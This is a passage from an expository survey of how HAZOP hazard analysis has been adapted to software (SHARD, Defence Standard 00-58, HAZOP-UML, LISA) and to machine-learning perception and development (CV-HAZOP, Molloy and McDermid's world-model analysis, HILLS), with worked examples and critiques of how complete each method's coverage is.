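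Counting interactions would make such comparisons less dependent on one accident. Seligmann, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing capability of scenario hazard identification methods*, treat an accident scenario as a network and calculate from its shape how much the interactions among plant, people and procedures contribute to it. They illustrated the measure by applying failure modes and effects analysis, BLHAZID and STPA to the start-up of a heat exchanger. They claim only that the measure shows initial promise, and they recommend further experiments. The comparison included HAZOP only through BLHAZID, and a method could score well even if some of the interactions it describes can't happen.

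Pasman and Rogers, who call HAZOP an elementary building block of process safety, accept most of Leveson's argument. They agree that nobody can identify all the possible upsets without considering the whole system, including its managers and regulators. But they object that although STPA works well from the top down, analysts who apply it to individual pieces of equipment and build up from there easily get lost in detail. In 2015 they knew of no adequate software to help. A chemical plant has hundreds of valves whose individual failures can kill people, and a HAZOP team has a routine for checking them.

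## What replaced pipes and flows when HAZOP was applied to software?

A HAZOP team needs a drawing that shows a system's parts and what passes between them. For software, the drawing is a design diagram, and data takes the place of liquid and gas. The IEC's international standard counts data and software as "material" and lists individual signals in a control system among the things a team can examine.

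A data-flow diagram shows each function of a program as a circle and each item of data as an arrow between circles, so each arrow can serve as a node. For example, if a program in a car reads the speed of the wheels, works out how hard to brake and sends a command to the brakes, the wheel speed and the brake command are each shown as an arrow.

| In a chemical plant | In software |
|---|---|
| Piping and instrumentation diagram | Data-flow diagram or another design model |
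| Liquid A moving along a pipe | Wheel speed passing from one function to another |
| Flow rate, pressure, temperature | Value, timing, order |
| "500 litres per minute, at most 3 bar" | "Within 1 km/h of the true speed, every 10 milliseconds" |

Other diagrams show other aspects of the same program. A state machine shows the modes a system can be in, such as "waiting" and "braking", and the events that switch it between them. The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a family of standard diagrams that includes state machines.

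Engineers were late to apply HAZOP to software. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, suggests that most of them saw safety as a matter for the whole system, so they worked out what the computer had to do and assumed it was safe if it did that correctly. ICI had CHAZOP (computer HAZOP), but it was a checklist compiled from past incidents. In 1992 J. V. Earthy suggested applying HAZOP to data-flow diagrams but proposed no guidewords. Burns and Pitblado soon proposed NO, MORE, LESS and WRONG for signals and actions.

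It was unclear how well the plant guidewords would carry over to software. MORE makes sense for a braking force, which can be too high, but not for a signal that can only mean "door open" or "door closed".

### SHARD

John McDermid and David Pumfrey of the University of York published a different set of guidewords in 1994. Their method, later named Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), borrows from research on how computers fail. It treats every transmission of data as a service that should deliver a particular value at a particular time.

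| Guideword | Meaning | Example for the brake command |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The service never happens | The driver presses the pedal and no command arrives |
| Commission | The service happens when nobody needs it | A command arrives while the driver is accelerating |
| Early | It happens too soon | One front brake acts before the other |
| Late | It happens too late | The command arrives half a second after it should |
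| Value | The data is wrong | The command asks for half the necessary force |

The first version had six guidewords, because it divided wrong values into those the receiving function could detect and those it couldn't. It also had a table that translated each guideword for every type of data and every way of transmitting it. In a trial on an aircraft system, the team spent so much time arguing over and revising the table that Pumfrey dropped it. In another trial, he then noticed that a late or missing message can also be detectable or undetectable, so detectability became a separate column in the worksheet, which left five guidewords.

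SHARD analysts work backwards from the system's outputs, because a computer can cause harm only through them. If an output has no dangerous failures, the flows that feed only that output need very little attention. An analyst who starts from the inputs has to trace every deviation through to the outputs before finding out whether it matters.

For each deviation, the analyst looks for causes in the flow itself, in whatever feeds it, and in whatever controls it. A brake command might be late because the cable failed, because the wheel speed arrived late, or because the operating system gave the processor to another program first. SHARD originally left out the hardware and the operating system, on the assumption that other engineers would show they were reliable. Pumfrey dropped this assumption after studying a computer-assisted braking system that used timing to choose which of its three processors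 was in charge. Scheduling faults could cause critical failures in that system, so the analysts recorded them for others to investigate.

The trials give some evidence that SHARD works. On the aircraft system, a team of five examined only seven flows in two days. For those flows, they found every safety-related failure that an earlier analysis had found and confirmed a suspected hazard that the system's existing hazard analysis had not described. However, some of the team had worked on the earlier analysis. An engineer at British Aerospace Airbus applied SHARD to a partly finished design and found a problem that the project team had discovered only in rig testing. The SHARD analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth of the redevelopment that followed. Neither trial measured how many hazards SHARD missed.

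### Can a service fail in any other way?

SHARD's five guidewords allow a neater coverage argument than the seven standard ones do. A service can go wrong only in whether it happens, when it happens or what value it delivers, and the guidewords cover all three.

To check this, suppose a brake command should arrive between times t₁ and t₂, with a value in the acceptable range V. If it arrives, its arrival time is t and its value is v.

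| What happens | Guideword |
|---|---|
| The command never arrives | Omission |
| t < t₁ | Early |
| t > t₂ | Late |
| t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂ and v is outside V | Value |
| t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂ and v is in V | None, because the service is correct |

Commission covers a command that arrives when none is due. The five guidewords leave no gaps, so the coverage argument holds for one message on one flow. A command that is both late and wrong fits two guidewords, so a team that applies all five will find it twice.

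The argument is less informative about a series of messages. If a flow should carry ten messages, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to lose at least one, and all belong to the single cell for omission. Brakes might cope with losing every other command but fail after losing five in a row. Pumfrey suggests considering a single loss, several consecutive losses and losses at regular intervals, and warns that his suggestions may not be exhaustive.

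Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. In another trial, engineers studied the messages that two missile launchers at opposite ends of a frigate exchange to avoid firing simultaneously. The engineers found that omission and commission were enough to describe any corrupted exchange. If messages C and D change places, for example, C is missing from its correct position (omission) and present in the wrong one (commission). But someone has to think of the swap before describing it this way.

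"Value" is the broadest of the five guidewords. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so if only one is correct, "value" covers 65,535 wrong ones. Pumfrey found no general prompts for dividing them up, because which ones matter depends so much on the application. OTHER THAN has the same weakness. For numbers, the plant guidewords MORE and LESS are more helpful, since they at least separate values that are too high from those that are too low.

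The five words also cover the ways a flow can go wrong more completely than the causes. If the braking function sends the right command on time but accidentally overwrites a number that the steering function has stored, the team will consider the possibility of a wrong steering value when it examines the steering flow. But SHARD's prompts for causes don't point to the braking function, because no arrow connects braking to steering.

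SHARD partly addresses hazards that involve no deviation. Before applying any guideword, the analyst must check that the flow's intended behaviour is safe. The analyst must judge this by the system's purpose, because the specification may be wrong. A HAZOP team normally takes the design intent as given. SHARD's check still depends on the analyst knowing what would be dangerous.

Pumfrey writes that the deviations suggested by SHARD's guidewords "will almost certainly exclude some which are possible", and he treats the words mainly as a way to start a discussion.

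### Defence Standard 00-58

While the York researchers were testing SHARD, the UK Ministry of Defence published a draft standard, 00-56, that for the first time named HAZOP as a method the ministry could require on defence projects. Contractors had no suitable guidance on applying HAZOP to computers, so the ministry set up a group of specialists from military and related industries. Cambridge Consultants then wrote Defence Standard 00-58 under contract. Pumfrey commented on the drafts, and some of SHARD's ideas appear in the published standard.

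Unlike SHARD, the standard recommends working forwards from the inputs, which Pumfrey considers wasteful. It also expects a full team. Pumfrey tried its draft procedures with SHARD's guidewords in the aircraft trial and decided that a team is worthwhile only for high-level designs. Detailed diagrams raised so many questions the team couldn't answer that one or two analysts who could phone for answers might have done better. On the braking system, two people working together got through more per person-hour than one working alone, who tended to run out of ideas or doubt the results.

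In 2000 the ministry issued a version titled *HAZOP studies on systems containing programmable electronics*. Researchers still cited it in 2016 as a model for adapting HAZOP to different kinds of diagram, though their citations don't show that the ministry still required it.

### HAZOP-UML

Robots that work close to people pose a further difficulty because the person's actions are part of the system. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, starts from three UML diagrams that describe behaviour. For each diagram, he lists the elements that can deviate and works out what each guideword means for them.

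| Diagram | What it shows | What the guidewords apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | A task, such as helping a patient to stand | Conditions that must hold before, during and after the task |
| Sequence diagram | Messages between person and robot, in order | Each message's order, timing, sender and receiver, guard condition and contents |
| State machine | The robot's modes and the changes between them | Each change's trigger, condition, action and destination |

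A message can be a physical contact, such as a patient pulling on the robot's handles. A guard condition is a test that must pass before the message is sent. Guiochet kept the standard guidewords but gave each a specific meaning. For example, when applied to a message's receiver, AS WELL AS means the message reaches a wrong object in addition to the right one.

One of the robots is a motorised walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up, walk and sit down. Before it lifts a patient, its battery must hold enough charge to finish the lift and later help the patient sit down. Applied to this condition, NO means the robot starts lifting with too little charge. It may then stop halfway, and the patient may fall. The analyst recommended calculating the highest possible power consumption in advance and using a cautious estimate of the charge.

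Standing up has nine such conditions and the method has six guidewords for conditions, so this one task produces 54 cells. The totals for the walking frame and two mobile factory robots are much larger. The table adds together the deviations from use cases and sequence diagrams.

| | Factory robot, PHRIENDS project | Walking frame, MIRAS project | Factory robot, SAPHARI project |
|---|---|---|---|
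| Conditions | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations found meaningful | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

For each robot, one analyst did most of the work, in less than half a month. At 160 working hours to the month, the analyst of the second factory robot spent less than two minutes on each deviation, and must have dismissed most of them almost at once. Only 6% of that robot's deviations were meaningful, against 45% for the first factory robot, yet its analysis produced the longest list of hazards. Both the robots and the analysts differed, so we can't tell from these figures which mattered more, but the number of filled cells is clearly a poor guide to the number of hazards.

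Guiochet checked the method against an independent kind of analysis only on the walking frame, whose hazards a safety analyst and robotics experts had already listed in a workshop. HAZOP-UML found everything on their list and added more. In his comparison, six of the 16 hazards have workshop entries. One addition, that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency, came up only once, in the use cases.

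The use cases revealed 14 of the 16 hazards and the sequence diagrams 13, with 11 in common. The capture-recapture formula, which is used to estimate fish populations, gives an estimated total of 14 × 13 ÷ 11 ≈ 16.5, so the two sets of diagrams together missed about half a hazard. But the same analyst examined both, so any hazard the analyst failed to recognise would be missing from both. The state machine added 215 deviations but no new hazards. Guiochet thinks it is still useful for finding causes.

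HAZOP-UML found more hazards than a workshop did, which is encouraging, but the workshop's list was clearly incomplete, so the comparison is little evidence of how many hazards remained unfound. Guiochet considers the guidewords sufficient to identify all the major hazards, but accepts that nobody can prove this and that no single technique finds every hazard. HAZOP-UML also leaves out ordinary machine hazards such as electrocution, which other standards cover.

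The factory-robot results show how a diagram limits what the grid covers. The PHRIENDS robot's diagrams contained no guard conditions, so the analyst had no cells in which to ask whether a guard could fail. They also didn't specify how often messages should be sent, and the analyst never used LESS for message frequency. The diagrams don't show the surroundings either, such as whether the room is dark, and Guiochet lists this omission as an open problem.

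### Conventional software and the four tests

A HAZOP needs a decomposition that exists before the analysis, limits influence between nodes to listed connections, gives each node an independent intent, and stays fixed until the next review. Conventional software, including the scaffold around a language model, meets some of these requirements well and others badly.

Engineers often draw design diagrams in order to write the program, so the decomposition exists before the safety analysis begins. But people can't walk along a program and compare it with the drawing, as they can with a pipe. Pumfrey warns that SHARD is much less valuable if the finished program differs from its design. Even an accurate diagram can divide a program arbitrarily. In the aircraft trial, designers had split some functions into several boxes because their drawing tool limited the number of arrows per box, and the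 team learned almost nothing from analysing those boxes. HAZOP-UML is slightly weaker on this test because the safety analysts drew the diagrams themselves, though robotics experts checked them and the projects also used them to define how the robots would work.

Software is weakest on the second test. A pipe physically holds its contents, but an arrow on a data-flow diagram doesn't restrict what the functions can do. Unless the hardware or the programming language forbids it, any function can overwrite memory that another function uses. Functions also compete for the processor, so one that runs too long can delay another even if they exchange no data. Pumfrey compares this with a plant, where a designer can fit a valve with a spring that closes it when the power fails. A software component has no such independent protection, because it needs a working processor and operating system to do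 anything.

Conventional software can easily pass the third test. Before writing any code, engineers can specify that a brake command must arrive within 50 milliseconds, and testers can later measure whether it does. This is harder with older systems. In one trial, York's analysts helped modify a naval gun control system that had been in service for more than ten years. Its designers had recorded little of their safety reasoning, so most of the study's actions were questions about how the system was supposed to work.

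Whether software passes the fourth test depends on how carefully changes are controlled. Software doesn't corrode, and engineers can identify exactly which version is running, but it is very easy to change. The braking study covered 73 deviations and took about 300 hours, partly because design changes forced the analysts to repeat a large part of the work at least twice. At one point they analysed the design as if their recommendations had already been adopted, and ended up with a study that matched no version of the design. Pumfrey concluded that each analysis must refer to one frozen version.

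### Repeating the analysis on the code

If the diagram leaves things out, analysts can examine lower-level details of the system. Pumfrey did this for a cockpit display in which critical and less critical programs shared processors. His second method, Low-level Interaction Safety Analysis (LISA), applies the SHARD guidewords to the computer's memory addresses, control registers and timing signals. For memory, omission means a program can't access memory it needs, and commission means it can access memory it shouldn't.

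This brings shared memory into the grid. The computer has a finite map of addresses, so the analyst can check that the list covers all of them, whereas nobody can check that a list of a plant's hazards is complete. Pumfrey also assumed that the less critical programs would always behave in the worst conceivable way. If the critical program was safe under that assumption, engineers could later change the less critical ones without repeating the analysis.

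The work took about ten person-months and drew on 1,250 pages of documents. It found no safety problems in the design, but it led to extra self-tests. Pumfrey qualified his conclusion that the system was suitable. He had not checked that the finished system matched the design, and for the requirement that the display detect a violation and shut down, he had considered only single failures. The list of nodes was complete, but the list of deviations might not be, because nobody can guarantee, he writes, that the failures considered for each address include all the possible ones.

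Other analysts work on the program text. In software fault tree analysis, which Leveson and Harvey described in 1983, the analyst starts from a dangerous output and traces backwards through the code to see whether anything could produce it. Leveson and Harvey applied it to a program of about 1,250 lines and found failures nobody had considered. But the trees grow quickly, and loops are especially hard to handle because each repetition needs its own branch. Leveson has said the method is practical only when a small part of the program is critical.

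A fault in the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, can turn a correct line of code into a wrong instruction. Analysts can't see this by reading the source code. They can study the instructions instead, but these are harder to read and there is much more material. Even the instructions don't show every route by which information travels. An attacker may be able to work out a secret key through a side channel, such as the time a calculation takes or the power it uses. This can happen while every value is correct and every message is on time, so an analyst would have a cell for the leak only if someone had already made calculation time or power use part of the intent.

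The grid also becomes much larger. With five guidewords per line, a program with 3,000 lines that each store a value would have 15,000 cells. Reviewing them at the pace Primatech suggests for chemical plants would take roughly 860 to 1,700 hours.

A single line of code also usually has no written requirement to deviate from. The requirement for a brake command comes from the car's stopping distance, but for a line that adds one to a counter, the analyst has to infer the intent from the surrounding code. If that code contains the mistake, the analyst may infer the wrong intent and conclude that the line is correct.

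## How has HAZOP been adapted to machine-learning perception?

A self-driving car has to find lane markings, vehicles and people in its camera images. Engineers usually train a neural network to do this, using many images labelled with the correct answers.

SHARD needs a statement of what each function should deliver. For a whole network, the closest thing to this is the set of labelled examples. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) note that developers don't explicitly specify what a trained network does, because training produces its behaviour. An engineer can write "report every pedestrian within 50 metres", but nobody can write down which images contain a pedestrian. There are 256^(640×480) ≈ 10^739,811 possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels with 256 shades. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues ask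 how anyone could mathematically describe all those that show a tree, or that don't show a car.

Dividing the network into parts doesn't help. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights and passes on the results. An analyst could list every layer and connection, much as Pumfrey listed memory addresses, but nobody decided what the 300th number in the seventh layer should be for a given image. The layers therefore fail the third test of a decomposition, which requires each node to have an intent independent of its observed behaviour.

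Two adaptations of HAZOP do not examine the network's internals. CV-HAZOP compares the scene with the conditions developers expected, and Molloy and McDermid compare the network's output with what is actually on the road.

### From the light source to the algorithm

Zendel and colleagues treat computer vision as a flow of information, carried first by light and then by digital data. They define a hazard as any circumstance that causes a loss of information. Their nodes, called locations, follow this flow: the light sources, the medium the light crosses (such as air or fog), each object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. The medium, for example, has five parameters: transparency, colour, texture, particles, and wave properties such as polarisation.

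The team added ten guidewords for space and time to the seven basic ones, for a total of 17. One of the new guidewords, "temporal periodic", covers a light that flickers 50 times a second. It would also have covered the surging fuel hose, which no standard guideword describes.

| Location and parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Visual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | MORE | Light stronger than expected | Overexposed objects |
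| Object, texture | NO | Object has no texture | Nothing to match between two images |
| Objects, positions | SPATIAL PERIODIC | Similar objects in a regular pattern | Algorithm confuses one object with another |
| Optics, aperture | WHERE ELSE | Reflections inside the lens | Algorithm treats a ghost image as an object |
| Electronics, exposure | LESS | Exposure too short | Details lost in the dark |

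For sunlight, "stronger than expected" means stronger than the developers assumed, because no designer sets the sun's brightness. This baseline is less definite than a pump's specified flow rate, especially if nobody wrote the assumptions down, though it is more durable. Molloy and McDermid note that a software update can change a vehicle's behaviour overnight, but low sun will still cause glare afterwards.

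In an article for *ERCIM News*, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked on the analysis over a year. At least three of the paper's authors covered each location, and the analysts then compared and discussed their results. They kept a combination as meaningful if any one of them had found an interpretation for it. The 52 parameters and 17 guidewords gave 884 combinations, from which the team produced 947 entries, because one combination can have several meanings.

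Merging this way makes sense in a search for hazards because it keeps good ideas that only one person had. But the paper gives only the merged total. Readers would need each analyst's count and the overlap between them to estimate, with the capture-recapture formula, how many hazards all the analysts missed.

### Do test datasets contain the hazards?

Zendel and colleagues wanted the list mainly to check test datasets. They tried it on stereo vision, in which a program matches points between images from two cameras and calculates distances from the shift. Six experts reviewed the 947 entries, judged 552 irrelevant to stereo vision, and could not judge another 106 from the images alone. They then looked for at least one example of each of the remaining 289 in three popular datasets.

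| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

An algorithm could therefore do very well on KITTI without being tested on about three quarters of the relevant hazards. All three datasets lacked many effects caused by multiple light sources, the medium or the sensor.

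The team also tested whether the hazards it found cause errors. It outlined the affected areas of the images and ran six matching algorithms. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over whole images. Boxes of similar size at random positions had about the same error rate as whole images, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference. The results on the KITTI dataset were erratic because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances also has trouble with reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces. KITTI has correct distances for only 37% of the pixels in the outlined areas.

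This is good evidence that the entries describe real problems, but not that the list is complete. To test completeness, someone would have to start from the places where algorithms fail and check whether the list has an entry for each.

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, found that different analysts could read the same generic checklist entry quite differently. They wrote a checklist for stereo vision, reducing about 750 generic entries to 117 precise descriptions, and applied it to five groups of datasets. Each group contained 14 to 16 of the hazards, and all five together contained 48. Fifty hazards appeared in none, including a cracked lens, a cloud of pollen and a camera between two parallel mirrors. The analysts set aside disputed entries, which presumably accounts for the other 19.

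KITTI's share fell from 26% on the first list to 12% on the second, although the 2017 analysis covered two KITTI datasets instead of one. The 2017 rules were stricter, requiring an example to fill a reasonable part of the image and have correct distances available. As with the cells in a chemical plant's HAZOP, the percentage depends heavily on how the list is drawn up.

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger hope that the list can replace a million kilometres of test driving with "the right 100 km". They reason that all images with a particular hazard, such as glare, form a class, and that a tester can examine one representative of each. This works in ordinary software when every input in a class follows the same path through the code and gets the same treatment. But a network may handle one patch of glare correctly and fail on a slightly larger one. The 2017 paper accepts that one example per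 hazard is too few for representative statistics and recommends tests of gradually increasing difficulty.

The algorithms in the 2015 test were hand-written. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, describes later work that applied the list to neural networks that label every part of a driving scene. His team collected 5,000 driving images, called WildDash 2, and rated each for the severity of ten hazards. For most of the hazards, including blur, occlusion and overexposure, a network trained on a standard collection of street images did clearly worse when the hazard was present. The team couldn't establish a significant effect for image distortion.

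WildDash 2 also contains images the network was never meant to handle, such as an indoor volleyball match. The correct response is to mark unknown regions as invalid. The network scored 17% on these images, against 38% on the whole benchmark.

By 2023 the published checklist had 1,470 entries. Some of the increase may come from splitting or recounting old entries, but a dataset that covered everything on the 2015 list might not cover the current one. Zendel writes that test data can never completely match the open world.

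### Errors in the car's picture of the road

Molloy and McDermid start instead with the mistakes that a perception system can make. They divide a self-driving vehicle into four elements, Sense, Understand, Decide and Act, and analyse the first two together. Sense and Understand produce a "world model", a record of the vehicle's surroundings. The decision software has nothing else to check this record against, so even when it works correctly, it can steer into a person whom the world model omits. Molloy and McDermid call a significant difference between the world model and reality a Hazardous Internal System State.

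This gives the analysts a baseline that doesn't depend on the network, because a person looking at the scene can usually tell whether there is a pedestrian on the crossing.

McDermid had helped devise SHARD, but he and Molloy did not use its five guidewords. SHARD assumed simple data, such as single numbers, and camera images are much richer. They went back to the eleven HAZOP guidewords and considered each one.

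| Guideword | Decision | Meaning or reason |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Kept | The system fails to identify a relevant object |
| MORE, LESS | Kept | It identifies too many or too few objects |
| AS WELL AS | Kept | It identifies an object that isn't there |
| PART OF | Kept | It fails to identify an element that is there |
| OTHER THAN | Kept | It puts an object in the wrong class, such as a pedestrian recorded as a static object |
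| REVERSE | Reinterpreted | A value has the wrong sign, so a pedestrian who is walking away appears to approach |
| EARLY, LATE | Kept | It identifies an object too early, causing a needless reaction, or too late |
| BEFORE, AFTER | Dropped | The contents of the world model matter, not the order in which they arrived |
| INTERMITTENT | Added | An object, or its class, changes from image to image |

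The guideword INTERMITTENT came from experience of real malfunctions. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had repeatedly changed her classification, and it identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Each time the class changed, another part of the program discarded the record of her movement, so at one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes instead of across the road. This made the changing label much more dangerous than it might have seemed to an analyst looking only at classification.

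The other examples are less serious. A system for guiding aircraft detected joints in the concrete as well as the painted lines (MORE), and a Tesla showed the moon as an amber traffic light (OTHER THAN).

The guidewords overlap considerably. NO and PART OF have nearly the same definition, and Molloy and McDermid suggest that experience might reduce several of the words to "false positive" and "false negative". Together, the guidewords cover the possible errors about one object fairly well. The system can miss the object, misclassify it, measure it wrongly, report it at the wrong time, or report an object that isn't there. But the guidewords cover only things the world model can represent. If the model has no entry for ice on the road, the team has no parameter to apply a guideword to.

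### The lane-keeping worksheets

Molloy and McDermid illustrate the method with an automated lane-keeping system, which they break down into five levels: the service the driver uses, the capabilities the service needs, the functions that provide each capability, the hardware and software that implement each function, and the sources of data. For example, the service needs to steer the vehicle, steering needs a function that recognises lane markings, and this function can use a forward camera. The analysts work at the boundary between capabilities and functions, before anyone has chosen a particular network.

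They also write a scenario for each analysis, because the same error has different effects on different roads. If the system identifies something besides the road as drivable (AS WELL AS), the car may drive onto the hard shoulder on a motorway or onto the pavement in a town.

Lane curvature shows how an error turns into a dangerous manoeuvre. A car travelling at speed v around a curve of radius r has a sideways acceleration of

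a = v² ÷ r

The analysis limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² in normal operation, a figure taken from a United Nations regulation. On a curve with a radius of 300 metres, this allows a speed of √(3 × 300) = 30 m/s. If the camera software reports a gentler curve with a radius of 400 metres (LESS curvature), the system allows √(3 × 400) ≈ 34.6 m/s. At that speed, the real sideways acceleration is 1,200 ÷ 300 = 4 m/s², a third above the limit.

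The camera-based lane-centring analysis applies ten guidewords to six parameters, which makes 60 cells. The worksheet has rows for 26 of them. None of these rows uses EARLY or LATE, although a late identification was central to the Tempe accident. The worksheets are only illustrations, and as with BSI's, a reader can't tell whether the analysts dismissed the cells without rows or never reached them.

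One entry in the emergency-braking worksheet also seems to be wrong. If the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away and the radar reports 50, automatic emergency braking would start too late, but the worksheet lists the consequence as braking too early and frustrating the driver. For the same deviation, the cruise-control worksheet correctly records that the car gets too close. The analysts considered the deviation in both worksheets, which is why the fifth premise, that the team recognises the consequences of what it examines, needs separate support.

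"Incorrect interpretation of camera data" appears as a possible cause in all 26 lane-centring rows. That phrase covers errors by the network, and the worksheet doesn't break them down any further. The method can still lead to useful requirements, such as rejecting impossible values, cross-checking one sensor against another, or choosing different training data. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that killed two people partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

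They anticipate the objection that competent designers would find such problems anyway, and reply that malfunctions in vehicles already on the road show otherwise. They also acknowledge that they analysed one type of sensor at a time. They leave failures that affect several sensors together, which can interact in complex ways, for further study.

### Errors that neither list would prompt

A network whose training images included no wheelchair users might fail to detect a woman crossing the road in a wheelchair, even on a clear day with a clean lens. No information would be lost before reaching the algorithm, so the scene would probably not count as a visual hazard in CV-HAZOP. An analyst could perhaps record it under OTHER THAN, but would have to think of wheelchairs first. Molloy and McDermid's method has a cell for an undetected pedestrian, but a team could fill it in correctly without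 mentioning wheelchairs.

CV-HAZOP provides a long but open-ended list of sensing situations. Molloy and McDermid's list of error types is short and nearly exhaustive, but it doesn't specify when each error will occur. An operator needs to know which situations cause which errors, but combining the lists would only give more questions to test. The wheelchair error also originates in data collection, which isn't part of the running vehicle.

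Measuring how often a network is wrong can capture errors that nobody has identified. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine such a measurement with HAZOP. They apply an extended HAZOP to the whole system and build a fault tree with probabilities. They then derive a limit for the learned component from the system's tolerable risk and estimate whether the component meets it. One way to set the tolerable risk is to require that the system be at least as safe as a human or a system without machine learning.

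For a classifier, the quantity they estimate is the probability of misclassification per random input. In simplified form, it is

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

where p is the probability that an input in operation comes from a particular region of the possible inputs, and e is the error rate in that region. The probabilities p make up the "operational profile". To estimate e, Dong and colleagues also consider small changes to an input, because such a change can sometimes alter a network's answer.

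An invented example with three broad regions shows how the pieces fit together.

| Condition | Share of images | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Dusk | 9% | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Glare | 1% | 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0028 |

Suppose that, in the fault tree, a collision requires both the camera's classifier and a radar to miss an obstacle, and that the radar misses one in 1,000. If the tolerable probability of a collision is one in a million, the classifier may miss at most one in 1,000. It misses 2.8 in 1,000, which exceeds that limit, and over a third of its errors come from the 1% of images with glare.

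This total includes errors on wheelchair users, even if no guideword suggests them, as long as they appear in the test inputs about as often as on the road. But the total is accurate only if the operational profile is. If 5% of images had glare, with correspondingly fewer in plain daylight, the total would rise to about 6.8 in 1,000. The multiplication in the fault tree also assumes that the camera and radar fail independently, and heavy rain might impair both. HAZOP still determines which hazards are in the tree, so one that the team missed has no branch or limit.

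Dong and colleagues tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They present their way of deriving requirements as the most practical for now, but do not think a definitive one exists yet.

### Work since 2025

Engineers often discuss these problems as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns danger from a system that has no fault but can't cope with a situation. Zendel puts visual hazards in this category. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. HAZOP's place in such work is still uncertain. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) compares hazard analysis methods for centres that control ships from shore. It lists HAZOP as applicable to SOTIF but doesn't establish how much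 of SOTIF any of the methods covers.

The older guidewords are still in use. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses SHARD for a robot that helps with breast imaging. Like Pumfrey, it warns against departures from the design, and it adds that the analysis also loses much of its value if the finished system differs significantly from the analysts' understanding of the design. With a trained network, that mismatch is hard to avoid.

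Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) start from STPA instead of HAZOP. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, they propose a modified version of STPA for software with machine-learning components, in which language models do part of the work and people oversee the critical steps. They argue that developers rarely adopt traditional hazard analysis because it takes so much time and expertise.

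*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) keeps HAZOP's idea of a deviation but changes how the list of deviations is made. It suggests that analysts could identify "deviation classes" for general-purpose AI through model testing, field testing and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. One candidate is distributional shift, a difference between the training data and the conditions of use, such as that between American and British roads. A list built this way would describe failures that really happen, but its coverage would be limited to failures that the tests had provoked.

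## Can guidewords be applied to a model's development instead of the model?

People design the steps that produce a trained network, although nobody designs its internals. If a car's network can't detect wheelchair users because its training images contained none, the mistake happened during data collection, which had a plan and somebody in charge. An analyst could therefore apply guidewords to the network's development instead of the network itself.

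Developers collect data, label or filter it, train the network, adjust it with further training, test it and release it. Each stage has inputs and outputs, such as a cleaned dataset, a network or a test report, so an analyst can draw the process as a flow diagram and treat each stage as a node.

This decomposition does well on three of the four tests. It exists before the analysis, because developers have to tell the programs that run the stages which file to read next. Most stages have an intent that can be stated in advance, such as "every picture of a rock carries the label 'rock'". The connections between stages are mostly files, which can be listed, but the list must also include feedback, such as ratings from users of one model that developers may use to train the next. The fourth test is harder to pass because developers change their methods with almost every release.

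### Three levels of an underwater robot

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, a method that analyses a system at three levels, with the development lifecycle in the middle. The paper illustrates it on an underwater robot that must find and enter a dock. The robot's camera sends images to YOLO, a widely used object-detection network. Other software estimates the robot's position from YOLO's output and plans a route.

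| Level | Nodes in the example | One deviation | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | User; hardware; data transmission | NO action | Erratic trajectory |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; deployment; localisation | WRONG label | Low prediction accuracy |
| Inside the network | Feature extraction; object detection | WRONG extraction | Wrong outputs |

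At the system level, the analysis is close to an ordinary HAZOP. The nodes come from a diagram of the robot's workflow. For example, if the camera's data stops for a moment, the robot takes no action and the current pushes it off course. The suggested safeguards include a second, acoustic guidance system and a route mapped in advance. The analysis also lists "misclassification" as a possible cause of a crash, but the system-level nodes don't help an analyst find out why the network misclassifies.

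To apply guidewords to development, the analyst moves down to the model's lifecycle. Qi and colleagues redefine some existing guidewords for this purpose. MORE and LESS refer to the amount of data, and PART OF means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also add five guidewords for the two lower levels: WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE, INCAPABLE (some of the data can't be labelled) and PERTURBED (an outside attacker has tampered with the data). They call the problems found at these levels "latent hazards" because a mislabelled picture, for example, can't hurt anyone until a network trained on it is used to control something.

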